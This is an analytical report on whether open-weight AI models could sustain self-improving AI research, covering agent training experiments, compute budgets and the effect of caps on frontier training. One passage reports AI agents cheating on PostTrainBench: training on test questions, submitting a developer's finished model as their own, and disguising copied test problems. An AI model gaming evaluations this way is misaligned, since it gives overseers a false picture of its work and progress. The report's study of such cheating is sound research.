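Users can also train the agent that does the research. Gao and colleagues, from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, built a collection of practice tasks called RSI-Dojo. In each task, an agent has to train a small model to do better on a data set. The team looked for data sets with automatic scoring in papers from leading conferences and on an existing test platform. They then dropped tasks that were unreliable or that failed to separate a strong model from a weak one, which left 281 of 547 candidates.

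Stronger models attempted these tasks for up to five hours at a time, and the researchers recorded every step. They then threw out every attempt that didn't improve the trained model, as well as records showing poor practices, such as training on very little data or trying one recipe after another without looking at the mistakes. That left 324 work sessions, which they split into 1,240 training examples for two open Qwen models.

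The larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, about the same as GLM-5.2's 29.5% in the same set-up. Before the training, it completed at least one valid training run in only 15 of the 28 tasks, and afterwards it did so in all of them. Its finished model beat the base model in 11 tasks before the training and in 26 after it. The smaller model, which has 9 billion parameters, improved its score from 7.7% to 16.5%.

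The larger model scored 53.3 on PostTrainBench-Lite when the researchers removed both the badly conducted and the unsuccessful attempts from its training examples. It scored 30.7 with one of these filters alone and 26.1 with the other. The trained model matched GLM-5.2, which was a better researcher than the models that supplied the training examples.

Someone who downloads a public model could repeat this without a frontier training run, and the result is valuable because a small model is cheap to run in many copies. But the result is narrow. The practice tasks closely resemble PostTrainBench, and the researchers acknowledge that these tasks don't represent longer research projects. It is unclear whether the trained model has become better at research in general or mainly at this kind of test.

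### 25,600 attempts at one problem

An older open model can beat the best known human solution to a problem if it makes enough attempts and learns from them. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) kept training gpt-oss-120b on the problem it was trying to solve. OpenAI had released this model in 2025, and it was already well behind the frontier. Their method, TTT-Discover, requires a problem for which a computer can score every proposed solution numerically, for example by measuring a program's running time.

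Each round works as follows:

1. The software chooses eight starting points from a store of earlier solutions. It prefers those that have led to the best results but also tries some that it has rarely used.
2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each starting point, 512 in all.
3. A computer runs and scores them. Invalid solutions get zero.
4. Training changes a small set of added weights so that the model becomes more likely to write attempts like the best ones.
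5. The new solutions go into the store, and the next round starts with the updated model.

The model makes 25,600 attempts over 50 rounds, and the result is the best solution it found. On Tinker, a rented training service, a run costs about $500, or about two cents per attempt, not including the cost of scoring.

The training step differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which tries to raise the average score. A discovery needs only one excellent solution, so TTT-Discover favours the very best attempts. An attempt with score *R* receives the weight

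*w* = *e*^(β*R*) / average of *e*^(β*R*) over the attempts from the same starting point

The number β sets how heavily the method weights the top scores, and the method adjusts it during training. Training makes attempts with a weight above 1 more likely and those with a weight below 1 less likely. If β is 2 and three attempts score 1, 2 and 3, their weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60. Ordinary training would not make the middle attempt more or less likely, because its score is exactly average, but TTT-Discover makes it less likely.

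Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried the method on mathematics, programming contests, biology and GPU kernels, the programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. The table includes problems where it fell short.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
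| TriMul kernel on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 4,531 | None | 2,198 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | None | 1,161 |
| DeepSeek MLA kernel on an AMD chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,654 | None | 1,669 |
| AtCoder geometry contest, points (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data, score (higher is better) | 0.64 | None | 0.71 |

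The kernels matter most for AI research, because faster ones let the same chips do more work. On TriMul, a calculation in the protein-folding model AlphaFold, TTT-Discover beat every human entry on all four types of chip. The contest's organisers found that its kernel used much the same strategy as the best human entries but executed it better. They also warned that the lower numerical precision could cause problems in full-scale use. On a kernel that DeepSeek uses to run its language models, TTT-Discover did no better than the top human entry.

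Continued training made a large difference. In a separate comparison on the H100, the full method's TriMul kernel ran in 1,203 microseconds. Without training, but with the same number of attempts and the same store of solutions, the best kernel took 2,061 microseconds, which was slower than the best human kernel. The best kernel from 25,600 independent attempts took 5,352 microseconds. People who have a model's weights can always add this training step, but users of a closed model can do so only if its owner allows it.

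The AtCoder result compares open and closed models more directly. An earlier system, ShinkaEvolve, scored 558,026 points using a mix of closed models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TTT-Discover started from the same program and scored higher with a single open model. An AI agent had written that starting program, which would already have placed fifth in the contest, so the open model made only the last part of the improvement.

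### Agents that train larger open models

Several developers of public models want their models to help improve themselves. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted at a technology forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be AI's biggest trend over the next year, as Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. In most published experiments, however, agents train an open model for a task other than research.

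The largest example is Amazon's *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), which used a group of agents to post-train Nvidia's Nemotron, an open model with 30 billion parameters, for a public logic-puzzle contest. In each of four rounds over several weeks, eight identical agents tested changes to the training recipe, a ninth summarised the results, and a tenth rewrote the research plan for the next round. The finished model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth of about 4,000.

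The contest rank is public, but Amazon itself reported that nobody intervened during the four rounds. People had also built and checked a starting workspace beforehand, with the base model, the data pipeline and the code for training and evaluation. Every round started from this same workspace, so the agents could concentrate on the recipe.

The agents judged their recipes by an internal test. In later rounds they raised its score to a record 0.93–0.94, mainly by improving results on one type of puzzle where they had been weak, but the contest score stayed at 0.84–0.85. The system concluded that the internal test no longer tracked contest performance, and it next planned changes that might lower the internal score while raising the contest score.

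A good human researcher would make the same correction. But the agents could make it because the contest gave them a second, more trustworthy score, which most open research questions don't have. The agents also used the contest's public ranking to guide their choices from round to round, so 0.86 may slightly overstate how well the model would do on new puzzles.

Amazon also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues had no human result to compare these runs with, so they present them only as evidence that the process works from start to finish at that size. Nemotron's weights are public, but it was the model being improved in every case, so its use doesn't show that a public model could have done the research.

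In *EvoTrainer* (2026), agents ran reinforcement learning on a coding model with 9 billion parameters and beat a human-designed training process by 4.39 percentage points. The agents revised their own diagnostic tools along the way. *AutoRL* (2026) notes that people still had to confirm each training launch and each promotion of a new version.

### What an automatic score can't decide

Nearly all these successes came on tasks with a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same pattern, with self-improvement working best where the feedback is most reliable. Their scale of reliability runs from a model's opinion of its own work at the weak end to formal proof checkers at the strong end. In almost all the papers, the model improves against a fixed outside standard, and people check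 the outcome.

Some AI research has results that can be measured directly, such as how fast a kernel runs or how much compute a training method needs to reach a given score. Public models with good software can probably speed up such work already. But a test like PostTrainBench starts after someone has decided what to improve and how to measure it. *G-CAST* (2026) makes this point about several automatic training systems, which optimize a predefined objective and don't have to check whether it is still the right one.

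Chen and colleagues think choosing research questions is the part of research that still needs people. A question's value may become clear only after months of work, so a model has no quick score to learn from. Unclear results cause a similar problem, as in the two NeurIPS cases where the original researchers rejected the agents' results. Those agents ran on closed models, so this weakness isn't limited to public ones.

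Search also becomes expensive when each attempt takes a long time to score. TTT-Discover could make 25,600 attempts because it could check each one within minutes. If every attempt needed a ten-hour training run like those in PostTrainBench, the same search would use 256,000 chip-hours and cost $640,000–770,000. Brute search takes the place of a good sense of what is worth trying, and a researcher who has that sense would need far fewer attempts.

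Automatic scores can also reward cheating. Rank and colleagues gave agents clear rules against training on test questions, and still found 23 suspected violations in one group of runs. MiniMax's open M2.5 model loaded a whole science exam and repeated it ten times in the training data. After several failed attempts, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 submitted the developers' finished model as its own. The closed Claude Opus 4.6 had the most suspected violations, 12 in 84 runs, and also performed best in that study.

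PostTrainBench gives a flagged run the score of the untrained model, so a run gains nothing from cheating if the checker detects it. In a feedback loop without such a checker, cheating would look like progress. Each new model could appear better than the last while the loop was selecting for models that are good at raising scores. Cheating by more capable models would also be harder to catch. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied test problems but left their logic the same.

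### From a better model to a better researcher

A feedback loop requires a model's research to produce a model that is better at research, and that new model to do the next round. Most of the experiments can't show this because the improved model is never used to do research.

The models that agents train in PostTrainBench are too small to do the research themselves. When Gao and colleagues tried Qwen3.5-9B as the researcher, it scored 7.7%, almost the same as the base models score without any training. A model with 4 billion parameters or fewer, trained for mathematics or medical advice, is unlikely to do better and couldn't replace GLM-5.2. In the Amazon experiment, Nemotron got better at logic puzzles but didn't take over any of the research. Only the agents' written plan carried over from one round to the next.

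TTT-Discover specially trains a model to produce a solution, and the model has no further use afterward. The solution can still help AI research if it is a faster kernel, because making training cheaper is one way for research to feed back into capability. But the gain is limited to one narrow component and can't grow very large.

RSI-Dojo comes closest to a feedback loop, because its models improved at AI research itself. But people designed the practice tasks and the filters, and the successful examples came from stronger models. Gao and colleagues say they didn't use their trained models to train an improved successor.

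A natural next step would be for the trained Qwen model to attempt the 281 tasks, keep its successful attempts and use them to train a new version of itself. If the new version scored clearly above 30% on PostTrainBench and could then repeat the process, that would be a small feedback loop in a public model. The first round might well work, since the Qwen model learned only from its teachers' best attempts and still matched a model better than those teachers.

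Later rounds would be harder. RSI-Dojo contains many difficult mathematics tasks, but the teacher models rarely solved them, so almost no examples passed the filter. The larger Qwen model then scored zero on the hard mathematics benchmark in PostTrainBench-Lite. A model that learns only from its own successes would likewise have few examples of the tasks it finds hardest, so it could keep improving only if each new version solved some tasks that the previous one could not.

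## Compute, data and staff that the weights do not supply

A public model that could improve itself would still need chips to run on and many more to test possible improvements. It would also need data, training software and, for now, people. The weights include none of these, so the cost of obtaining them determines who could start a feedback loop with a downloaded model.

### One research cycle

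OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI research as a series of steps that all have to go right, where a failure at any one can hold up the rest. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training, and add the ideas that worked to a main model's training run.

Suppose a team with a downloaded model suspects that a successor would learn faster from a different selection of text. The team's agents read earlier work and write the code, which uses inference compute, the computing power for running a finished model. They then use experimental compute to train dozens of small models on different selections and repeat the most promising runs at a larger size. Only the last step, training the successor, uses what people usually call training compute.

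The team also needs a large stock of text and practice tasks, code that can train one model across thousands of chips, and people to decide whether a result is good enough to risk the training run on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

### What a research budget buys

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of its released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

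The estimate is rough. The total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000–100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90–165 days at $1.50–3 an hour each. Those ranges put the cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, and even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the research budget.

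Smaller developers follow the same pattern. When the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of the models that the companies released:

| Company | R&D compute over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
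|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs, so the price of a final run is a poor guide to the cost of inventing a better model.

Someone who copies a known method should be able to skip many of the failed experiments, so Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, fits that expectation, but its share falls to about 12% without its video models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit. Data from three companies isn't enough to tell how much copying saves.

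Saving on experiments helps a follower reach the frontier, but a feedback loop that went past the frontier would have to discover for itself which methods work. Z.ai and MiniMax have stayed within months of companies that spend over twenty times as much, but this does not show that they could make the same progress with nobody ahead of them.

### The cost of 30,000 agents

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold, and its use has kept growing since.

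*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen.

For 30,000 agents running on a public model, the easiest cost to calculate is that of the text they write. If each agent writes 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or 180,000 an hour, and a hosting company charges $3 per million tokens, each agent's text costs $0.54 an hour. Running all 30,000 nonstop for a year would then cost about $142 million in text.

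That speed and price are assumptions, but they can be checked against a known hardware price. The 32-chip machine on which Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 costs $64 an hour, so it would have to serve about 120 such agents at once to match $0.54 an hour each. The whole group would then need about 250 machines, or 8,000 chips. If a machine could serve only 12 agents at that speed, the group would cost ten times as much to run.

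The actual cost is probably much higher, because agents usually read far more than they write. An agent that has worked on a program for hours may have to reprocess the code, the instructions and its earlier results at each step. Two records of actual use give an idea of the difference.

Anthropic set nine Claude agents to work on an AI safety problem in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they worked for over 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of compute. That is about $22.50 per hour of agent work. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Dividing that by 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work gives about $53 an hour, though this is very rough because the spending is a median and the agent time is probably an average.

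| Basis of the estimate | Cost per agent-hour | 30,000 agents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Written text only, at an assumed $3 per million tokens | $0.54 | $142 million |
| Anthropic's nine agents | $22.50 | $5.9 billion |
| OpenAI's usage at list prices | About $53 | About $14 billion |

The two higher estimates overstate the cost of a public model. Both are for closed frontier models, OpenAI's list prices presumably include a profit, and Anthropic's $18,000 may include chips for experiments. But even if a public model cost a tenth as much per hour as Anthropic's agents did, 30,000 agents would cost about $590 million a year.

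However, agents don't write constantly. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If the same 30,000 agents made them, each made one about every 80 seconds on average, and many were presumably waiting for something to finish.

A hundred agents would cost far less, about $560,000 a year if one 32-chip machine can serve them. A start-up could easily pay that and get a lot of code written, but it would have more trouble finding the chips to run that code.

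### Trading agents for experiments

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what their team would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, according to OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration*. The questions were hypothetical, and the answers are little help in judging how well agents would do with 1% of the compute.

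Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic's acceleration has an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Under this formula, a group with as much human and AI labour as a frontier company but a hundredth of its research compute would progress at about 13% of the company's pace (0.01^0.45). It would need about 43 times as much labour to match the company's pace without more compute.

That formula assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing compute. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is exactly 1 in this formula. If σ is above 1, researchers can replace compute with labour quite easily, for example by designing experiments better and running fewer of them. If σ is below 1, extra labour helps less and less, and a fixed number of chips caps the pace of research.

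A more general formula shows how low the ceiling could be. If *K* is research compute and *L* is labour, and both have equal weight, then research effort is

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If *K* and *L* both start at 1, *F* also starts at 1. If only labour then grows and ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero and *F* can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 32 times the starting pace when ρ is −0.2 (a σ of 0.83), 4 times when σ is 0.67, and twice when σ is 0.5. Forethought's 2025 research note *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also gives a ceiling of about 30 for a ρ of −0.2, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers.

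A dramatic acceleration would be possible with a ceiling of 30 but not with a ceiling of 2. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' pay rose while the price of computing fell. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee.

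By that measure, compute seems easy to substitute for staff. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, which gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58.

But perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to their company's best model, and those models have grown much larger. In that case, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10 when they counted experiments this way. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace experiments at all.

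Both results come from the same 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the data are too weak to show which is right. The companies don't publish their research compute, so the economists assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The results would be the same for any constant fraction, but not if the fraction changed over time. In the second calculation, a constant fraction implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. Some of the wages come from job advertisements, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

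The first calculation uses better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out a sign that it is wrong. If only the amount of compute mattered, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. This is a reason to take the experiment-based version seriously, though not to trust its exact number.

The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If small experiments are enough, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of them, so the compute shortage eases as the software improves. If experiments have to be frontier-sized, the shortage doesn't ease this way, because the same gain also makes the frontier model that they must match more advanced. In that case, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, according to *What if automating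 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which finds the evidence mixed.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate how much a shortage of compute could lower the return to research, the first factor in the acceleration condition. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and its quantity is fixed, only the third that comes from labour can grow. That cuts the return by a factor of about three, to below 1.

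Ho and Whitfill propose to test such assumptions by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. A company could, for example, double the chips of some teams, leave the others unchanged, and compare how much each group improves its models. Ho and Whitfill also want studies of how improvements change with scale, and experiments that separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

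Outsiders could run a cheap version of the first test by giving the same public model different numbers of chips. In one crude example, GLM-5.2 did better on PostTrainBench with more chip time, but the agent software also differed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the chips.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Small experiments are also less useful if the best ideas look unimpressive in small models. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the innovations responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they made training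 less than 10 times more efficient.

The main exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a modest level of skill at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early form of Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

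They found a second gain of this kind, worth 3.7x in 2023, from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In total, they could account for a gain of 3,360x, or nearly twelve doublings, and more than ten of those came from these two changes.

The factor of 352 comes from a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured trend would change the result a lot. The study also ends in 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models or the growth of post-training. But the Transformer's advantage already grew with scale within the experiments, so that basic finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

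If the estimate is even roughly right, people with small budgets have benefited much less from algorithmic progress than frontier companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study for a yearly efficiency gain of 1.5x at small scale, compared with 2.5x at the frontier. A loop running on a few chips would therefore start from a slower rate of progress than the 3x used in the 15% calculation.

Scale also affects which ideas researchers discover. Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" project (2026) is a good test case because it has an AI agent run experiments on a single graphics chip. The agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model briefly, checks the score, and keeps the change if the score improved. Anyone with one suitable chip can run such a search overnight.

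Such a search could have found the Transformer, which already far outperformed the LSTM in small models. It would miss a method that does worse in small models but better in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues think such methods may exist. Most of the methods it keeps would probably be small improvements of the kind that added up to less than 10x over a decade. METR's agents ran out of cheap gains of this kind on NanoGPT after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

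Testing each idea at several sizes would help, because an advantage that grows from one size to the next may keep growing. Frontier companies rely on such trends too. But the trends can mislead, so someone eventually has to pay for a large run to check whether the advantage holds. Before the second large gain, the older rule for dividing compute, published in 2020, also came from experiments at several sizes, and later researchers traced its errors partly to the models having been too small.

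### Data, code and staff

Most of the text for the first stage of training is easier to get than the other remaining inputs. Qian writes that American and Chinese companies largely draw on the same finite pool of internet text. But the specialised examples and practice tasks for post-training aren't readily available online, and even Chinese developers still buy them.

A capable model can produce some of this data itself. RSI-Dojo's practice tasks show that this works for problems whose solutions can be checked, at least when people design the process. Generating the data also takes compute. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a forecasting project, projected that a leading company automating its research would use 20% of its compute to generate artificial training data, 35% for experiments and only 5–10% to run the AI researchers. This suggests that running the agents could be one of the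 smaller uses of compute.

Developers rarely publish all the code for training a frontier-sized model, and agents are still bad at writing some of it. Without help, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. The rate was 29% for jobs that involved building environments for training and testing models, and 25% for those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

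OpenAI has specialists who can step in when an agent fails at these jobs, while a small team with a downloaded model may not. The success rates also come from people working inside a system that already functions. Building such a system is presumably harder, although a newcomer can start from open-source training software and may not need OpenAI's scale.

OpenAI specialists quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* said people still supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Post-training and safety specialists credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one doubted that people would remain better at picking ideas for long.

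A developer doesn't need thousands of employees to build a near-frontier model, however. DeepSeek evidently did it with a small expert team, and at the end of 2025 it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount. This doesn't show that such a team could make discoveries as fast as a frontier company, because DeepSeek could learn from what others had already shown to work. Qian reports that Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American laboratories do, and that their shortage of chips makes them less attractive to researchers, who can't try as many ideas there.

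### Who could assemble everything

| Actor | Strongest inputs | Main shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Public models and code, spare time | Chips for anything beyond small experiments |
| Start-ups | Expert staff, rented chips | Money to run many agents and large experiments together |
| Open-weight developers | Their own data, training code and experienced staff | Advanced chips, especially in China |
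| Cloud companies | Very large numbers of chips | Chips not already promised to customers |
| States | Money and legal power | Experienced staff and, in many cases, chips |

Hobbyists can already use public models for the cheapest kinds of AI research, such as tuning small models or writing faster kernels. A dedicated amateur could afford the $500 TTT-Discover runs, but no hobbyist could use public models to train a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro from scratch. Amateurs who share their results could matter more together than any one of them does alone, but frontier companies can read those results too.

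A well-funded start-up could run the full cycle on a small scale, but it would quickly have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments. The $142 million for the text written by 30,000 agents is almost exactly what MiniMax spent on all its research compute in a year, so a company of MiniMax's size couldn't afford as many agents as Anthropic and also test their ideas. It could run a few hundred agents and spend the rest of its compute budget on experiments.

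The start-up's loop also has to improve its model faster than waiting for the next public release would. If the start-up progresses at 13% of a frontier company's speed, it needs almost eight months to match one month of the frontier company's progress. By then, somebody has probably released a public model better than its own. The start-up can build on that release, but its progress then comes mostly from other people's research. In principle, self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require a large budget, but a loop that starts slowly would have to accelerate for a long time before it mattered to anyone else.

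Developers of open-weight models already have their own compute, data and staff. Moonshot, for example, trained K3.1 Pro with data and code that it didn't publish. These companies don't need public releases to start a loop, because they have their own models before anyone else does. They are short of chips, however. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That figure includes serving customers, but it is far more than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Z.ai and MiniMax reported for research.

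Cloud companies are the strongest candidates to start a feedback loop outside the frontier laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably isn't used by frontier developers, so the hardware for a large research programme exists elsewhere. Much of it is already used for other work, and some owners would rather rent it out, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google. Amazon has chips, its own public model (Ergo), and researchers who have already used agents to post-train models with up to 550 billion parameters. If a public model is capable enough to start a loop, a company like Amazon could try it without first finding chips or hiring staff.

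Companies can also reassign chips quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the number of chips it allocated to experiments with that class of model fell by 59% within a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Reassigning chips would be harder for a cloud company, which would have to break contracts with customers, but the hardware would not be an obstacle.

States could in principle buy or commandeer what they lack, but money and electricity aren't enough. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. A government without experienced developers at home would also have to attract them from companies that pay extremely well. China's government is in a better position because it could order several AI companies to pool their chips and data, which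 they have little reason to do by choice.

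## What a limit on frontier training would stop

A limit on frontier training would leave researchers with most of these inputs, including their chips, data, code and existing models. They could keep looking for better ways to train AI, but they couldn't use what they found to build a model beyond the present frontier.

### The link that a limit cuts

If Anthropic's researchers discovered how to train an equally good model with half the compute, their existing Claude models wouldn't improve. By the estimate behind the 15% condition, the discovery would be worth about 4.5 ECI points, but only in a newly trained model. If nobody trained one, the AI that helps with research would stay the same, and the next discovery would come no faster.

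In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, this link is *k*, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The strength of the core loop is *b* × *x* × *k*, so a complete halt to training would reduce the loop's strength to zero by making *k* zero, however much AI helped the researchers. A cap on frontier runs is weaker because it blocks large successor models, but better algorithms can still raise capability in other ways.

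Developers can use the new methods to train smaller models. They can give an existing model more post-training, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. They can improve the software that turns a model into an agent, as TrainExplorer did for GLM-5.2. They can also reduce the compute a model needs, so that the same chips run more AI researchers.

Post-training may be the largest of these gaps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a graph of the base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The graph uses little held-out text, and the change in how the models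 split words may distort it. But if it's roughly right, a limit on pretraining in 2023 would have stopped little of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then most likely build smarter AI despite the limit on pre-training. This is their judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much further post-training can go without better base models.

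### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

Suppose governments cap training runs at the compute used for today's best public models, which are about 8 ECI points behind the frontier. A capped run could then match today's frontier only if better algorithms supplied those 8 points. ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor of *e*, so algorithms would have to become about *e*^(8/6.5), or 3.4, times as efficient.

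If *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency, the time this takes in years is

8 / (6.5 × ln *g*)

If progress is 3x a year, the cap holds for about 1.1 years. At 1.5x a year, the rate at small scale, it holds for about three years, since 1.5³ is about 3.4.

The sum assumes that better algorithms raise ECI as much as more chips do, and that regulators count calculations but ignore how well a company uses them. The right value of *g* also depends on where the cap is set. Many of the biggest past gains from better algorithms were larger in larger training runs, so a low cap would erode more slowly than one near the frontier.

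Both results also assume that researchers keep making progress at a steady rate, which in the past took ever more staff and chips. A limit might stop that growth, because investors have less reason to pay for research that nobody can use in a bigger model. If staff, chips and AI help stay fixed, and the return to research is 1 in its simplest form, researchers add the same absolute amount to efficiency every year. If the pace starts at 3x a year, they add about 1.1 times the original efficiency annually. The capped run needs an extra 2.4 times the original efficiency, which takes them 2.2 years to add.

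AI-assisted research could shorten these times, but a cap also limits the assistance. Anthropic already has frontier models, so a capped run gives it no better assistant until the run produces a model that surpasses them. A team using only public models gains sooner, because each capped run gives it a better assistant than it had. If each ECI point adds 9% to the team's research effort and nothing else grows, the team closes the gap in about 1.5 years.

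METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests a more pessimistic case. If algorithms under the cap also improved twice as fast, at 9x a year instead of 3x, the 8 points would take less than seven months. Using METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, they would take between four and a half and ten months. Progress under the cap would probably be slower than this, because METR measured models whose training compute was also growing.

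| Research under the cap | Time for a capped run to gain 8 points |
|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 1.5x a year | 3.0 years |
| Efficiency grows 2.5x a year | 1.3 years |
| Efficiency grows 3x a year | 1.1 years |
| 3x at first, then no growth in staff, chips or AI help | 2.2 years |
| The same, but AI help grows 9% per point | 1.5 years |
| Twice the 3x pace throughout | 0.6 years |

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is the one empirical check on how much capability can rise when pretraining does not improve. It compares open reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the open frontier has risen about 14 points a year, as the closed frontier has, these models gained about 7 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap would again close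 in 1.1 years.

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the 3x figure comes from pretraining and Ivanov's gains came from post-training. A cap only on pretraining compute would allow both. Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to closed models, especially if a cap pushed companies to put everything into post-training. They might then find more gains in post-training than they do now, or run out of easy ones.

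To keep a compute cap at the same level of capability, governments would have to lower it as algorithms improve. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to a third of its original size after one year and a ninth after two. Each reduction would mean more companies and universities had enough compute to exceed the cap, so enforcement would get harder the longer the limit lasted.

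### Public models after the frontier stops

If the frontier stopped advancing tomorrow and open-weight developers kept up a pace of 14 ECI points a year, they would close the 8-point gap in about seven months. They might not keep up that pace, because they have relied on having somebody ahead of them.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. Besides distilling American models, they save compute by using methods that American companies have already shown to work, and they train on the same practice environments more cheaply. They also pick up ideas through blog posts, conversations at parties and spying. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without these advantages.

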